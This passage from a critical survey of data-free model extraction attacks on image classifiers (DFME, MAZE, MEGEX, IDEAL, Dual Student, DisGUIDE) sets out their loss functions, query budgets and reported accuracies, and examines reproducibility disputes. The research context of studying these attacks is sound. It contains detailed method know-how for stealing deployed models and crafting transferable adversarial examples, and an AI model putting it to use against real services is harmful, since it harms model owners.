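Using a small number of directions is clearly better than using ten here, although chance seems to play a part, given the order of five and eight. The choice mattered less over a whole run, and $m=10$ ended with comparable accuracy even though more than two thirds of its queries went to the generator. Truong and colleagues suggest that rough estimates are enough early on, when the substitute provides little useful signal. On their project page, they add that DFME is a bigger threat to models installed on a user's own device, where queries are typically free and unlimited.

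### DFME's loss: comparing logits

MAZE measures disagreement with the KL divergence, as Micaelli and Storkey did. Truong and colleagues replaced it with a loss on logits, the raw scores that a network computes before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. If $v_i$ are the target's logits, its probabilities are

$$t_i = \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{v_j}}.$$

Writing $w_i$ for the substitute's logits, DFME's $\ell_1$ loss adds up the absolute differences:

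$$\mathcal{L}_{1} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} |v_i - w_i|.$$

Fang and colleagues had already made a similar change in distillation, because the KL gradient fades as the student improves. To see why it does, differentiate the KL divergence with respect to the image:

$$\nabla_x D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\nabla_x t_i\,\log\frac{t_i}{s_i} + \nabla_x t_i - \frac{t_i}{s_i}\nabla_x s_i\right].$$

Now write $t_i = s_i(1+\delta_i)$, where $\delta_i$ goes to zero as the substitute approaches the target. For small $\delta_i$, $\log(1+\delta_i) \approx \delta_i$. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradients $\nabla_x t_i$ add up to zero, and so do the gradients $\nabla_x s_i$. What remains is

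$$\nabla_x D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{K}\delta_i\,\big(\nabla_x t_i - \nabla_x s_i\big).$$

The gradient of the $\ell_1$ loss has a similar form, but with a sign in place of $\delta_i$:

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{1} = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\operatorname{sign}(v_i - w_i)\,\big(\nabla_x v_i - \nabla_x w_i\big).$$

In both formulas the bracket can shrink as the two networks become alike. The KL gradient shrinks further because each bracket is multiplied by a $\delta_i$, which also goes to zero. If the target gives a class 90% and the substitute gives it 89%, $\delta_i$ is about 0.011, while the sign in the $\ell_1$ gradient is still 1 or −1. Truong and colleagues say they can't prove a general result without further assumptions, but their measurements on CIFAR-10 are consistent with the algebra. As the substitute's accuracy rose, the KL gradient shrank considerably, while the $\ell_1$ gradient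 shrank more slowly and by less.

The new loss needs the target's logits, and the target returns only probabilities. Taking logarithms nearly recovers them:

$$\log t_i = v_i - \log\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{v_j} = v_i + C(x).$$

The unknown constant $C(x)$ is the same for every class, so subtracting the mean log-probability removes it:

$$\log t_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log t_j = v_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}v_j.$$

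This equals $v_i$ exactly if the target's logits average zero. For example, logits of 2, 0 and −2 give probabilities of about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, whose logarithms are about −0.143, −2.143 and −4.143. Subtracting their mean, −2.143, gives back 2, 0 and −2. In three networks that Truong and colleagues checked, the mean logit was within about 0.00002 of zero, and the recovered values had errors of about the same size. Log-probabilities without the mean subtracted were off by about 4 to 5.

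The attack doesn't need the mean of the target's logits to be zero. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a substitute that learns the centred logits still copies the target's answers. The same is true of plain log-probabilities, but they work badly, probably because $C(x)$ changes from image to image. The substitute has to learn $C(x)$ as well, and the generator can raise the loss by finding images where $C(x)$ is hard to predict, even if the two networks agree on every probability.

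Recovery also needs precise probabilities. If a service rounds a tiny probability to zero, its logarithm is undefined.

### Copying accuracy

Kariyappa and colleagues report accuracy as a fraction of the target's. In the first version of *MAZE*, the substitutes reached 0.91 to 0.99 of the target's accuracy with 30 million queries, and the CIFAR-10 substitute scored 89.85%. The later version gives a range of 0.90 to 0.99, compared with 0.13 to 0.69 for the attack by Papernot and colleagues, which starts from a few real images, and 0.52 to 0.97 for Knockoff Nets. An attack using random noise reached only 0.11 on CIFAR-10. Kariyappa and colleagues also tested a variant of MAZE that starts from about 100 real images.

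Truong and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 classifier with 20 million queries and the SVHN classifier with 2 million. They also changed DFME's loss to see how much each part contributed, and wrote their own version of MAZE for comparison.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 (target 95.5%) | SVHN (target 96.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| DFME, $\ell_1$ loss on recovered logits | 88.1% | 95.2% |
| DFME, KL divergence | 76.7% | 84.7% |
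| DFME, $\ell_1$ loss on plain log-probabilities | 73.2% | 94.4% |
| MAZE, reimplemented by Truong and colleagues | 45.6% | 91.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the $\ell_1$ loss adds 11.4 points over the KL divergence when the logits are corrected, but does worse than the KL divergence when they aren't. On SVHN, the correction adds less than a point. The KL divergence reaches 84.7% there, barely above the 84.1% that Truong and colleagues got from random noise, so the generator added almost nothing with this loss.

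The vanishing gradient probably doesn't fully explain the gap on CIFAR-10. DFME trains its generator with Adam, which rescales gradients by their recent size, so a gradient that is small everywhere wouldn't slow the generator much on its own. The substitute trains with plain stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't rescale gradients this way. Both networks use the same loss, so the experiment can't show which of them benefits from changing it. The $\ell_1$ loss also makes the substitute match the target's scores for unlikely classes, which have little effect on the KL divergence.

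With 30 million queries, DFME reached 89.9% on CIFAR-10. It does much worse with more classes. On CIFAR-100, Beetham and colleagues list it at 26.46% after 20 million queries, compared with 77.99% for the target. Truong and colleagues measured only copying accuracy. Later papers tested how well DFME's adversarial examples transfer.

### How accurate the gradient needs to be

Truong and colleagues tested the single-direction estimate by flipping its sign at random half the time. The generator still moved just as far at each step, but it was as likely to lower the disagreement as to raise it. The substitute's accuracy on CIFAR-10 never passed 20%. So the generator's updates need to favor a useful direction, even if only very weakly, and not just keep changing the images.

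In MAZE, at least, a more accurate gradient than the estimated one seems to bring only modest gains. When Kariyappa and colleagues gave the generator the target's true gradient, which a real attacker wouldn't have, accuracy at reduced query budgets rose by 3.8% on average.

*MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) describes a case where the attacker could get the true gradient. Some services explain their predictions by showing which pixels mattered. The simplest such explanation, Vanilla Gradient, gives the derivative of each class's probability with respect to every pixel. This is $\partial T/\partial x$, the one factor missing from the generator's gradient. An attacker who receives it needs no shifted copies, so each round takes only $B(N_G + N_C)$ queries. With the usual one generator update and five substitute updates, that is 6/7 of the queries needed with $m=1$ and 3/8 of those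 needed with $m=10$.

Miura and colleagues compared MEGEX with DFME on CIFAR-10, using the $\ell_1$ loss for both and averaging five runs.

| Queries | DFME | MEGEX |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 33.6% | 72.1% |
| 10 million | 74.5% | 90.4% |
| 20 million | 80.6% | 92.3% |

The exact gradient helps most at the start. By 10 million queries MEGEX had passed the 88.1% that Truong and colleagues report for DFME at 20 million. On SVHN the exact gradient made no difference, and both attacks reached 92.5%.

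With the KL divergence, the exact gradient made no difference on CIFAR-10 either, and both attacks finished at 72.1%. This helps explain the small gain in MAZE, which also uses the KL divergence. It also means noisy estimates can't be the reason the KL divergence does badly. Miura and colleagues blame vanishing gradients, which are just as small when the attacker knows them exactly.

MEGEX is more useful for measuring how many queries gradient estimation adds than for making adversarial examples. FGSM and PGD need the gradient of the target's loss, which a service provides when it returns Vanilla Gradient explanations. The attacker could therefore run those methods directly on the target, and would need a substitute only to work offline. MEGEX also assumes that the service returns the raw derivatives for all the classes, which is 30,720 numbers per image for a ten-class CIFAR-10 model. Miura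 and colleagues didn't test explanation methods that smooth or combine gradients.

### The dispute over MAZE's results

Truong and colleagues got 45.6% from their version of MAZE, about half the 89.85% in the original paper. They describe this version as their best effort from the published details, and they note in a footnote that MAZE's authors declined to share their code. They used 20 million queries and the original paper used 30 million, but that can't account for a gap of 44 points, since DFME gained less than two points from the same increase.

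I doubt that 45.6% is the best MAZE can do. Truong and colleagues' own KL version of DFME uses the same loss and the same way of estimating gradients as MAZE, and it reached 76.7% with far fewer directions. Their version of MAZE also did reasonably well on SVHN. Poorly chosen settings, such as the optimiser or learning rate, are a more likely cause of the low accuracy than a flaw in the method. Truong and colleagues say that accuracy can be sensitive to such choices, and their query budgets don't include the queries needed to find good ones. None of this confirms the 89.85%, however, and the best independent result with a KL loss is still well below it.

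The two papers also seem to disagree about whether one direction is enough. According to Truong and colleagues, the MAZE team could not get the attack to learn on CIFAR-10 with $m=1$. The first version of *MAZE* reports only that $m=1$ lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 20 million queries, and that the number of directions had little effect at 30 million. DFME works with $m=1$ at 20 million, but it uses a different loss, so both findings could be right.

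Running the code that Kariyappa and colleagues later released should easily settle the question, but nobody seems to have published an independent run. *Model-Guardian* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists MAZE at 45.60% and DFME at 88.10% on CIFAR-10, but these figures exactly match Truong and colleagues', so they are probably copied and don't independently confirm the results. Its 26.46% for DFME on CIFAR-100 likewise matches Beetham and colleagues' figure, even though the paper states a budget of 10 million queries for that dataset, half of what Beetham and colleagues used.

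DFME's code was public from the start, but its results have also been hard to reproduce in full. Miura and colleagues built on that code and got an average accuracy of 80.6%, 7.5 points below the published result. Even this average overstates how well the attack works. In a few runs the substitute didn't learn at all, and they restarted any run that was still below 40% after 10 million queries, whereas an attacker would have to count the queries used in failed runs too.

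## Training the generator to cooperate with the substitute

In 2022 several groups blamed failed runs like these on the contest between generator and substitute, and proposed that the two networks cooperate instead. The attacker picks a class, and the generator learns to make images that the current substitute assigns to that class. The attacker owns both networks, so this step takes no queries to the target. The attacker queries the target only to label the finished images.

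### The case against competition

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker can't measure the disagreement between substitute and target accurately enough to train a generator on it. Taken literally, this is too strong, because with soft labels a single query gives the exact disagreement on an image, and the attacker lacks only its gradient. The claim is fairer for hard labels, since the attacker can't tell how large a disagreement is.

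They ran both earlier attacks to show the consequences. In DaST, the losses of both networks fluctuated sharply, the substitute's accuracy stayed around 10%, and the attack success rate fell as training went on. In DFME, the substitute's loss stayed close to zero while its accuracy on real images remained low. The substitute already matched the target on the generated images, so it had little left to learn from them.

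This is good evidence about small query budgets, but not about large ones. Zhang and colleagues allow 250,000 queries in most of their CIFAR-10 comparisons, which is enough for only about 140 rounds of DFME, whereas Truong and colleagues ran about 11,200 rounds. Zhang and colleagues accept that the competing attacks become more stable later in training. Their argument therefore matters most to an attacker who pays for each query.

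Hong and colleagues also criticize DaST and DFME for drawing fresh noise at every update, so that each batch of images trains the substitute for only one step before an unrelated batch replaces it.

### A generator that needs no queries

In the attack by Zhang and colleagues, each epoch begins with a new generator whose weights are random. The attacker draws a batch of noise vectors and a random class $y$ for each, then updates the generator ten times to lower the loss

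$$\mathcal{L}_G = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat{y}_k \log s_k + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_H.$$

Here $s_k$ is the probability the substitute assigns to class $k$, $\hat{y}$ is a softened version of the requested label, and $\mathcal{L}_H$ is an entropy term that spreads each batch across the classes.

Without the softening, the first term is $-\log s_y$, which is DaST's label-control loss. Zhang and colleagues drop DaST's disagreement loss and make label control the generator's main objective. The target no longer appears in the formula, so the attacker can compute the generator's gradient exactly.

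The gradient is exact, but it is computed through the substitute instead of the target. The images are meant to resemble the target's training data, on the reasoning that the target would give such images the requested labels. As in DaST, the loss ensures only that the substitute gives them those labels.

*Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) gives some independent support for the swap. Its generator was also trained with the substitute's gradients, and the method reached 84.51% accuracy on CIFAR-10 using hard labels and synthetic starting images. But the generator still competes with another network, so the result supports using the substitute's gradients more than giving up competition.

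Label smoothing, the softening step, takes some probability from the requested class and shares it among all the classes. With ten classes and a smoothing factor of 0.2, the requested class gets 0.82 and each of the others 0.02. Cross-entropy is lowest when the substitute's output equals the label, so training pushes the generator toward images for which the substitute gives the requested class a probability of 0.82 rather than 1. Zhang and colleagues vary the amount of smoothing at random to get more varied images within each class.

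Starting each epoch with a new generator also keeps the generator from settling on one kind of image, since each one has to produce only the current batch.

### Three losses for the substitute

Once the images are ready, the attacker queries the target and trains the substitute on the sum of three losses. The first is ordinary distillation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} = d\big(T(x), S(x)\big),$$

where $d$ is the same distance as in DaST. The second loss counts an image again if the two networks choose different top classes:

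$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}} = d\big(T(x), S(x)\big)\cdot \mathbf{1}\big\{\arg\max T(x) \neq \arg\max S(x)\big\}.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Images that meet this condition lie between the two networks' class boundaries, so training on them should bring the boundaries together. The attacker already has both networks' outputs, so computing this loss requires no further queries.

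For the third loss, the attacker uses PGD on the substitute to turn $x$ into an adversarial example $\hat{x}$, and then asks the target about $\hat{x}$ as well:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = d\big(T(x), S(x)\big)\cdot \mathbf{1}\big\{\arg\max T(\hat{x}) = \arg\max S(\hat{x})\big\}.$$

This loss gives extra weight to images whose adversarial examples already transfer, on the theory that the two models' boundaries are close there. It is the only extra loss that needs new queries, one per image. It also wastes much of what they provide, because it uses the target's label for $\hat{x}$ only to decide whether $x$ gets extra weight, when the attacker could also have trained the substitute on $\hat{x}$.

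Zhang and colleagues weight all three losses equally, so an image counts once, twice or three times. They still use disagreement between the substitute and the target to choose which finished images get more weight, which requires only the two models' outputs and no gradient of the target.

Removing either extra loss lowered the attack success rate on every dataset they tested.

| Version | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
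|---|---|---|---|
| All three losses | 77.13% | 99.26% | 94.36% |
| Without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}$ | 73.69% | 96.02% | 91.58% |
| Without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ | 74.06% | 97.34% | 90.12% |

The drops are small, between two and four points. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$. An attacker who left it out would save up to half the queries and could use them on new images, but the paper doesn't report whether the version without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ did this.

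The paper isn't entirely clear about how many queries the attack uses either. Its algorithm saves the images from all ten generator updates and trains the substitute on them, which would take at least 2,560 queries per epoch at a batch size of 256, but the figure in the text is 256 per epoch, or one batch.

### Reported results

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues report 61.9% substitute accuracy and a 98.0% untargeted success rate after 60,000 queries. In the same comparison, DFME reached a 97.8% success rate with a substitute that was only 43.9% accurate. The paper's text gives DFME's query count as 400 million, but its graph shows 4 million, which is almost certainly right. An accuracy of 43.9% is plausible for 4 million queries, since it falls between the accuracies that Miura and colleagues measured for DFME at 1 million and 10 million queries.

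The next table compares the attacks at 250,000 queries, with a limit of 8/255 on the change to any pixel value. The first three columns of results are for hard labels. DFME wasn't designed for these, so Zhang and colleagues adapted it using DaST's framework.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | DaST | DFME | Zhang and colleagues, hard labels | Zhang and colleagues, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, untargeted | 27.61% | 39.66% | 86.13% | 83.89% |
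| BIM, untargeted | 34.43% | 42.07% | 99.22% | 99.32% |
| PGD, untargeted | 26.99% | 40.51% | 99.41% | 99.02% |
| FGSM, targeted | 6.54% | 12.62% | 34.57% | 31.54% |
| BIM, targeted | 7.81% | 18.32% | 76.95% | 73.93% |
| PGD, targeted | 7.41% | 16.76% | 72.27% | 69.14% |

The targeted results are the most impressive because random disturbance can't explain them. Hard labels also did about as well as soft labels. That makes sense for the generator, which never uses the target's output, but is more surprising for the substitute, which trains on it.

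On MNIST, the success rates reported for 10,000 queries are nearly identical to those for 20,000, so one of the query counts is probably a mistake. The CIFAR-10 target was a ResNet-34 and the substitute was a ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same family. An attacker who guessed a less similar design might do worse. The people who designed the attack reported these results, and other groups got weaker results when they later reran it.

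### MEGA: confidence in any class

Hong and colleagues developed a similar attack, MEGA, which doesn't request a class at all. Its generator raises the substitute's confidence in whichever class the substitute already prefers:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = -\log \max_k s_k.$$

The reasoning behind this loss is that a well-trained target is confident about real photographs, so an image that gets a confident answer is a good query. But a confident answer doesn't show that an image resembles a photograph, because image classifiers can also be very confident about meaningless patterns. And if an untrained substitute assigns most images to one class, this loss doesn't push the generator toward the other classes.

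MEGA also changes the training schedule. The attacker draws one set of noise vectors and keeps it for the whole attack. In each round, the attacker generates images from these vectors, queries the target for their labels, trains the substitute on the labeled images until its loss stops falling, and only then updates the generator.

Hong and colleagues prove that the substitute's loss converges under this schedule, given two assumptions. First, after the substitute is trained in each round, it gives every generated image the same top class as the target does. Second, updating the generator makes both networks more confident about the images.

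Suppose both networks assign an image to class $c$. The substitute's loss on the image is $-\log s_c$. Updating the generator raises $s_c$, which lowers the loss. Training the substitute then lowers the loss further or leaves it unchanged. Since the loss never rises and can't go below zero, it must converge.

The proof is correct under its assumptions, but the result is of limited use to an attacker because it covers only images generated from the fixed noise vectors, not accuracy on real images. The proof also shows that the objective oddly allows the substitute's loss to fall without the substitute learning anything, because the generator lowers that loss by supplying easier images.

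With hard labels, MEGA's substitute reached 89.43% accuracy on MNIST and 52.04% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. DaST reached 68.69% and 33.07%. MEGA needed about 340,000 queries to reach its best accuracy on MNIST, compared with 21.5 million for DaST. MEGA's accuracy also rose almost steadily, which helps an attacker who can't test the substitute on real images.

The adversarial examples were less successful. On MNIST, untargeted BIM examples made with MEGA's substitute fooled the target 65.26% of the time, compared with 27.83% for DaST and 80.24% for a substitute trained on real digits. On CIFAR-10, MEGA's untargeted attacks succeeded 60.02% of the time, barely above DaST's 56.25%, and its targeted attacks succeeded 0.20% of the time.

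A targeted rate this close to zero suggests that the substitute had learned very little about the target's boundaries, and that many of the untargeted successes came from the target's sensitivity to any disturbance. Zhang and colleagues reported a far higher rate, 76.95%, for an attack built on the same idea. The substitutes may explain part of the difference, since Hong and colleagues used a network with four convolutional layers to imitate a ResNet-34.

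*Exploring and Exploiting Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023), a later paper by Robert Birke and the three researchers behind MEGA, added a second generator network. One network explores the range of possible images, and the other uses the high-quality ones it finds. The resulting substitutes reached 67% to 96% of the target's accuracy on four datasets.

### IDEAL: one query per image

*IDEAL* (Zhang, Chen and Lyu, 2022) simplified the attack further. It keeps the random classes, the entropy term and the new generator in each epoch, but drops both extra losses for the substitute, which trains on the target's hard labels with plain cross-entropy. It queries the target exactly once per image.

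With 250,000 queries on CIFAR-10, IDEAL's substitute reached 68.82% accuracy, compared with 93.85% for the target. With the same number of queries, DFME reached 37.91% and DaST 15.41%. IDEAL reached 96.32% on the digits in MNIST after 25,000 queries, but its accuracy was much lower when there were many classes, at 36.96% on CIFAR-100 after 2 million queries.

Zhang, Chen and Lyu also report that IDEAL beat DFME by 5.83 points with a fiftieth of the queries. In that test DFME reached 57.94% after 10 million queries, whereas Truong and colleagues got 85% from about the same number with soft labels. The claim therefore doesn't hold for DFME at its best.

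They don't report attack success rates, so it isn't known whether IDEAL's substitutes produce better adversarial examples.

Their ablations explain more about cooperative training than the comparison does. Without the cross-entropy term, which trains the generator to produce images of a particular class, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 10.68%, about chance. Accuracy fell less, to 55.32%, when they kept one generator throughout the attack. The number of generator updates per epoch also made a large difference.

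| Generator updates per epoch | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 30.25% | 57.56% | 68.82% | 62.45% | 58.69% |

A generator that gets better at its assigned task can make the attack worse. With 50 updates, the substitute classified every generated image correctly but did poorly on real photographs. With ten updates, it got only 63.78% of the generated images right but learned more. Zhang, Chen and Lyu attribute this to overfitting, in which too much training produces images that suit the current substitute but provide little information about the target.

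### What can a confident image teach?

Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, object that the substitute learns little from images it classifies confidently, because the target usually gives them the same label. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Image Priors for Black-box Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, object instead that the gradients of an "immature student" are unreliable for training a generator.

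A cross-entropy example shows how much the first objection matters. Suppose the substitute gives a requested class 99% and divides the rest evenly among nine others. Its loss is $-\log 0.99$, or about 0.01, if the target agrees, and about 6.8 if the target chooses another class. The substitute therefore learns much more from queries on which the target disagrees, and a cooperative generator does nothing to make those more frequent.

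The two objections therefore apply at different times. An untrained substitute with ten classes agrees with the target only about a tenth of the time, so nearly every early query corrects a mistake. The images are therefore informative even though the substitute can't yet guide the generator in a useful direction. Later the substitute guides the generator better, but the target agrees with it on more of the images it classifies confidently, so fewer queries correct a mistake.

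One of IDEAL's tests suggests that the substitute learns mostly from these corrections. Zhang, Chen and Lyu trained a classifier on generated images without distillation, presumably using the requested classes as labels. It scored 22.64% on SVHN, compared with 87.65% for a substitute trained on the target's outputs. The generated images are poor examples of the digits they are supposed to show, but the target's outputs on them are still useful for training the substitute.

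Several of the design choices already described partly answer the objection. Stopping the generator early leaves images that the substitute hasn't fully learned. Label smoothing helps in the same way: if both models choose the same class and the substitute gives it a probability of 82%, the loss is about 0.2 instead of 0.01. Zhang and colleagues' boundary loss gives more weight to images that the two models classified differently, but it can't produce more of them.

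Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack*, have a more direct answer. They train a cooperative generator for ten or fifteen updates per epoch and store its images. Before each query, they move a stored image towards the substitute's class boundaries by raising the entropy of its output:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x H(S(x))\big), \qquad H(S(x)) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k \log s_k.$$

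The entropy $H$ is high when the substitute spreads its probability over several classes. Ten steps of size $\eta = 0.03$ turn an image that the substitute classifies with high confidence into one with high entropy. These steps use only the substitute, so they require no queries to the black-box model. The attacker can change the image as much as necessary because it doesn't have to look realistic.

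Their CIFAR-10 target had been trained to resist adversarial examples and was 82.57% accurate. The substitute reached 77.86%, compared with 74.24% when they instead moved each image towards equal probabilities for all classes and 67.78% when they queried with ordinary adversarial examples. Where to query near the boundary clearly matters. But the comparison doesn't include ordinary training on unmoved images, so it doesn't show how much moving them helps.

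Yuan and colleagues also randomly alter the generated images, for instance by shifting them, while training the generator. A generator that trains on the substitute's gradients can learn to produce adversarial examples for the substitute, with fine patterns that make it classify an image as a cat, for example, but don't affect other networks. Small alterations tend to destroy such patterns. Leaving out this step lowered accuracy by 2.87 points, compared with 0.76 for leaving out label smoothing.

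The attack used 38.4 million queries, nearly twice DFME's 20 million. Training the generator uses no queries, but each of the 500 substitute updates per epoch needs new labels for 256 moved images. Halving the number of queries lowered accuracy by two to four points.

Vo and colleagues reran both attacks on CIFAR-10 with 50,000 generated images. IDEAL reached 67.58% accuracy, close to its published result, and the attack by Yuan and colleagues reached 76.50%. Vo and colleagues' own method, DIP-KD, reached 83.41% without a generator. It makes images by mixing random noise at several scales, warping the results and blending pieces of different images. A first student trained on these images was already about 78% accurate, so a cooperative generator was no better here than well-designed random patterns. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, DIP-KD reached 28.03%, while the attack by Yuan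 and colleagues reached 30.52%.

DIP-KD still makes some use of the substitute's gradients. Vo and colleagues use the first student to make the images more distinct from one another, which adds another 3.14 points on CIFAR-10. The student is fairly accurate by then, so their results better support waiting until the substitute has learned something than never using it as a guide.

Researchers also disagree about whether generated images should be clear examples of their classes. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Effective Data for Surrogate Training Towards Black-box Attack*, found that making images of different classes more alike worked better than making them more distinct, which is what a generator does when it aims for high confidence. But uncertainty alone isn't enough. Pei and colleagues add other losses to the cooperative classification loss, and in their ablation the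 loss that draws images towards the boundary did worst when used by itself.

*Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) removed both competition and class requests. Its generator trains only to spread each batch across the substitute's classes. With soft labels and 20 million queries, the substitute reached 88.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.9% for DFME in the same tests. IDEAL's accuracy had fallen to chance without class requests, but IDEAL used hard labels and far fewer queries. A generator can evidently do without competition even with as many queries as DFME was designed to use. However, Liu and colleagues concede that difficult images also help, because DFME did nearly as well with much less variety.

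## Using disagreement between two substitutes in place of the target

Dual Student Networks (Beetham and colleagues, 2023) and *DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, 2023) share the aim of MAZE and DFME, which is to find images that the substitute gets wrong, but they do not estimate the target's gradient. Instead, the attacker trains two substitutes on the target's outputs and trains the generator to produce images on which the two disagree. Since the attacker owns both substitutes, they can compute the generator's gradient exactly, without querying the target.

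### Why disagreement between copies reveals mistakes

If two copies give different answers for the same image, they can't both match the target. Beetham and colleagues express this with the triangle inequality:

$$\|S_1(x)-S_2(x)\| \;\le\; \|S_1(x)-T(x)\| + \|S_2(x)-T(x)\|.$$

Suppose one substitute gives "frog" a probability of 90% and the other gives it 30%. Whatever the target's probability is, the two errors add up to at least 60 percentage points, so at least one substitute is wrong by 30 points or more. With hard labels, the attacker can be sure that a substitute is wrong only if the two substitutes choose different top classes.

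The generator trains to increase the left-hand side. Its gradient is the same as in the original contest, except that the second substitute replaces the target, so no factor is missing.

Beetham and colleagues also say that raising the left-hand side ensures that one of the substitutes moves further from the target. That doesn't follow, because the left-hand side is only a lower bound on the sum of the substitutes' errors. Suppose the substitutes give "frog" 0.9 and 0.5 while the target gives it 0.1. The substitutes differ by 0.4, and their errors add up to 1.2. If the generator then changes the image so that the substitutes give 0.9 and 0.4 and the target gives 0.6, the difference rises to 0.5 but the total error falls to 0.5. The new image is still a useful query, but less useful than the original.

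### What both copies miss

The inequality gives no information about images on which the substitutes agree. In a toy example, each image is a single pixel with brightness from 0 to 1. The target classifies an image as a frog if its brightness is below 0.3 or above 0.8, and as a cat in between. Each substitute has learned only one boundary, at 0.25 for the first and 0.4 for the second.

| Brightness | Target | First substitute | Second substitute |
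|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | frog | frog | frog |
| 0.25 to 0.3 | frog | cat | frog |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | cat | cat | frog |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | cat | cat | cat |
| 0.8 to 1 | frog | cat | cat |

The generator learns to produce images with brightness between 0.25 and 0.4, where the substitutes disagree. Training on the target's labels for these images moves both substitutes' boundaries to 0.3, the correct value. The substitutes then agree everywhere, so their disagreement can no longer guide the generator, but both are still wrong about every image brighter than 0.8. With soft labels, a generator that used the target's estimated gradient could still find this region, because the target's score for "frog" starts to rise as the brightness approaches 0.8.

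The mistake also spoils the attack. Suppose the attacker wants the target to misclassify an image of a frog with brightness 0.9. Darkening it by slightly more than 0.1 would be enough, because the target's boundary is at 0.8. But if the substitutes' score for "frog" falls steadily as brightness rises, an attacker who follows their gradients will brighten the image and move it away from that boundary.

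Attackers who choose from existing images face a similar problem. *Army of Thieves* (2024) trains several copies of the target and queries it only on images the copies are uncertain about. It adds the images the copies are most confident about to the training data without querying the target, so a mistake they all share could become a training label.

### Dual Student Networks

Beetham and colleagues keep most of DFME's settings. In each round, the attacker updates the generator once and then trains both substitutes on five new batches of images. Both substitutes learn from the same target outputs, so the second one adds computation but no queries. The substitutes train with the $\ell_1$ loss for soft labels and cross-entropy for hard labels. The generator uses the $\ell_1$ distance between the substitutes' outputs in both cases, because its loss doesn't depend on the target's output.

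The experiments used a ResNet-34 target and ResNet-18 substitutes. The query budget was 2 million for Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and the German traffic signs, and 20 million for the two CIFAR datasets.

| Dataset | DFME, soft labels | Dual Student, soft labels | DFME, hard labels | Dual Student, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.17% | 91.17% | 48.91% | 80.53% |
| Traffic signs | 96.35% | 96.40% | 85.69% | 93.20% |
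| SVHN | 95.33% | 95.72% | 93.87% | 95.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.10% | 91.34% | 68.40% | 78.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.46% | 45.32% | 6.91% | 9.77% |

The second substitute helps most with hard labels, where forward differences give the generator almost no information. The comparison is reasonably fair, since Beetham and colleagues gave DFME a different loss for hard labels that raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 56.35% to 68.40%. But neither attack works on CIFAR-100 with hard labels. Beetham and colleagues suspect that the generator rarely produces images of some classes, and nothing in its loss corrects this.

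In one hard-label test on CIFAR-10, the attacker started without knowing the number of classes. The substitutes gained a new output each time the target returned a class they hadn't seen. They reached 74.95%, less than four points below the result when the attacker knew there were ten classes. So unlike DaST, this type of attack doesn't depend on knowing the number in advance.

DFME makes seven queries for every five that Dual Student makes over the same number of updates. From this difference alone, Dual Student should use about 29% fewer queries. The actual saving depended on the accuracy the attacker wanted, as these soft-label results for CIFAR-10 show.

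| Accuracy reached | DFME | Dual Student | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4.89 million | 3.57 million | 27% |
| 80% | 7.02 million | 5.54 million | 21% |
| 85% | 11.56 million | 6.43 million | 44% |

Up to 80% accuracy, the second substitute therefore seems to help only by making the extra queries unnecessary. The better gradient clearly helps only at 85%.

This is surprising, since the second substitute's gradient was closer to the true one than DFME's estimates were. But DFME estimates the gradient from a single random direction, which on CIFAR-10 is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient, so even a poor estimate can be closer. DFME's random errors also largely cancel over a long attack, whereas a mistake that both substitutes share misleads the generator in the same way each time.

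Training on disagreement also improved a substitute that another attack had already trained. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* introduced DFMS-HL, whose generator is trained to imitate a set of outside or synthetic images and balance the classes, but not to find the substitute's mistakes. Beetham and colleagues took the finished substitute from their own run of DFMS-HL, paired it with an untrained one, and continued training for another million queries. Its accuracy rose from 79.61% to 85.06% on CIFAR-10, but by only 0.6 points, to 36.38%, on CIFAR-100.

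### DisGUIDE: disagreement, diversity and replay

DisGUIDE measures disagreement with the standard deviation of the substitutes' probabilities. For a batch of $B$ images and $K$ classes,

$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\frac{1}{BK}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\operatorname{std}\big(s^{(1)}_{ik},\, s^{(2)}_{ik}\big),$$

where $s^{(1)}_{ik}$ and $s^{(2)}_{ik}$ are the probabilities that the two substitutes give to class $k$ for image $i$. The standard deviation of two numbers is proportional to the gap between them, so with two substitutes this is an $\ell_1$ distance multiplied by a constant. Rosenthal and colleagues chose the standard deviation because it also works with three or more.

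They add a second term that spreads the images across the classes:

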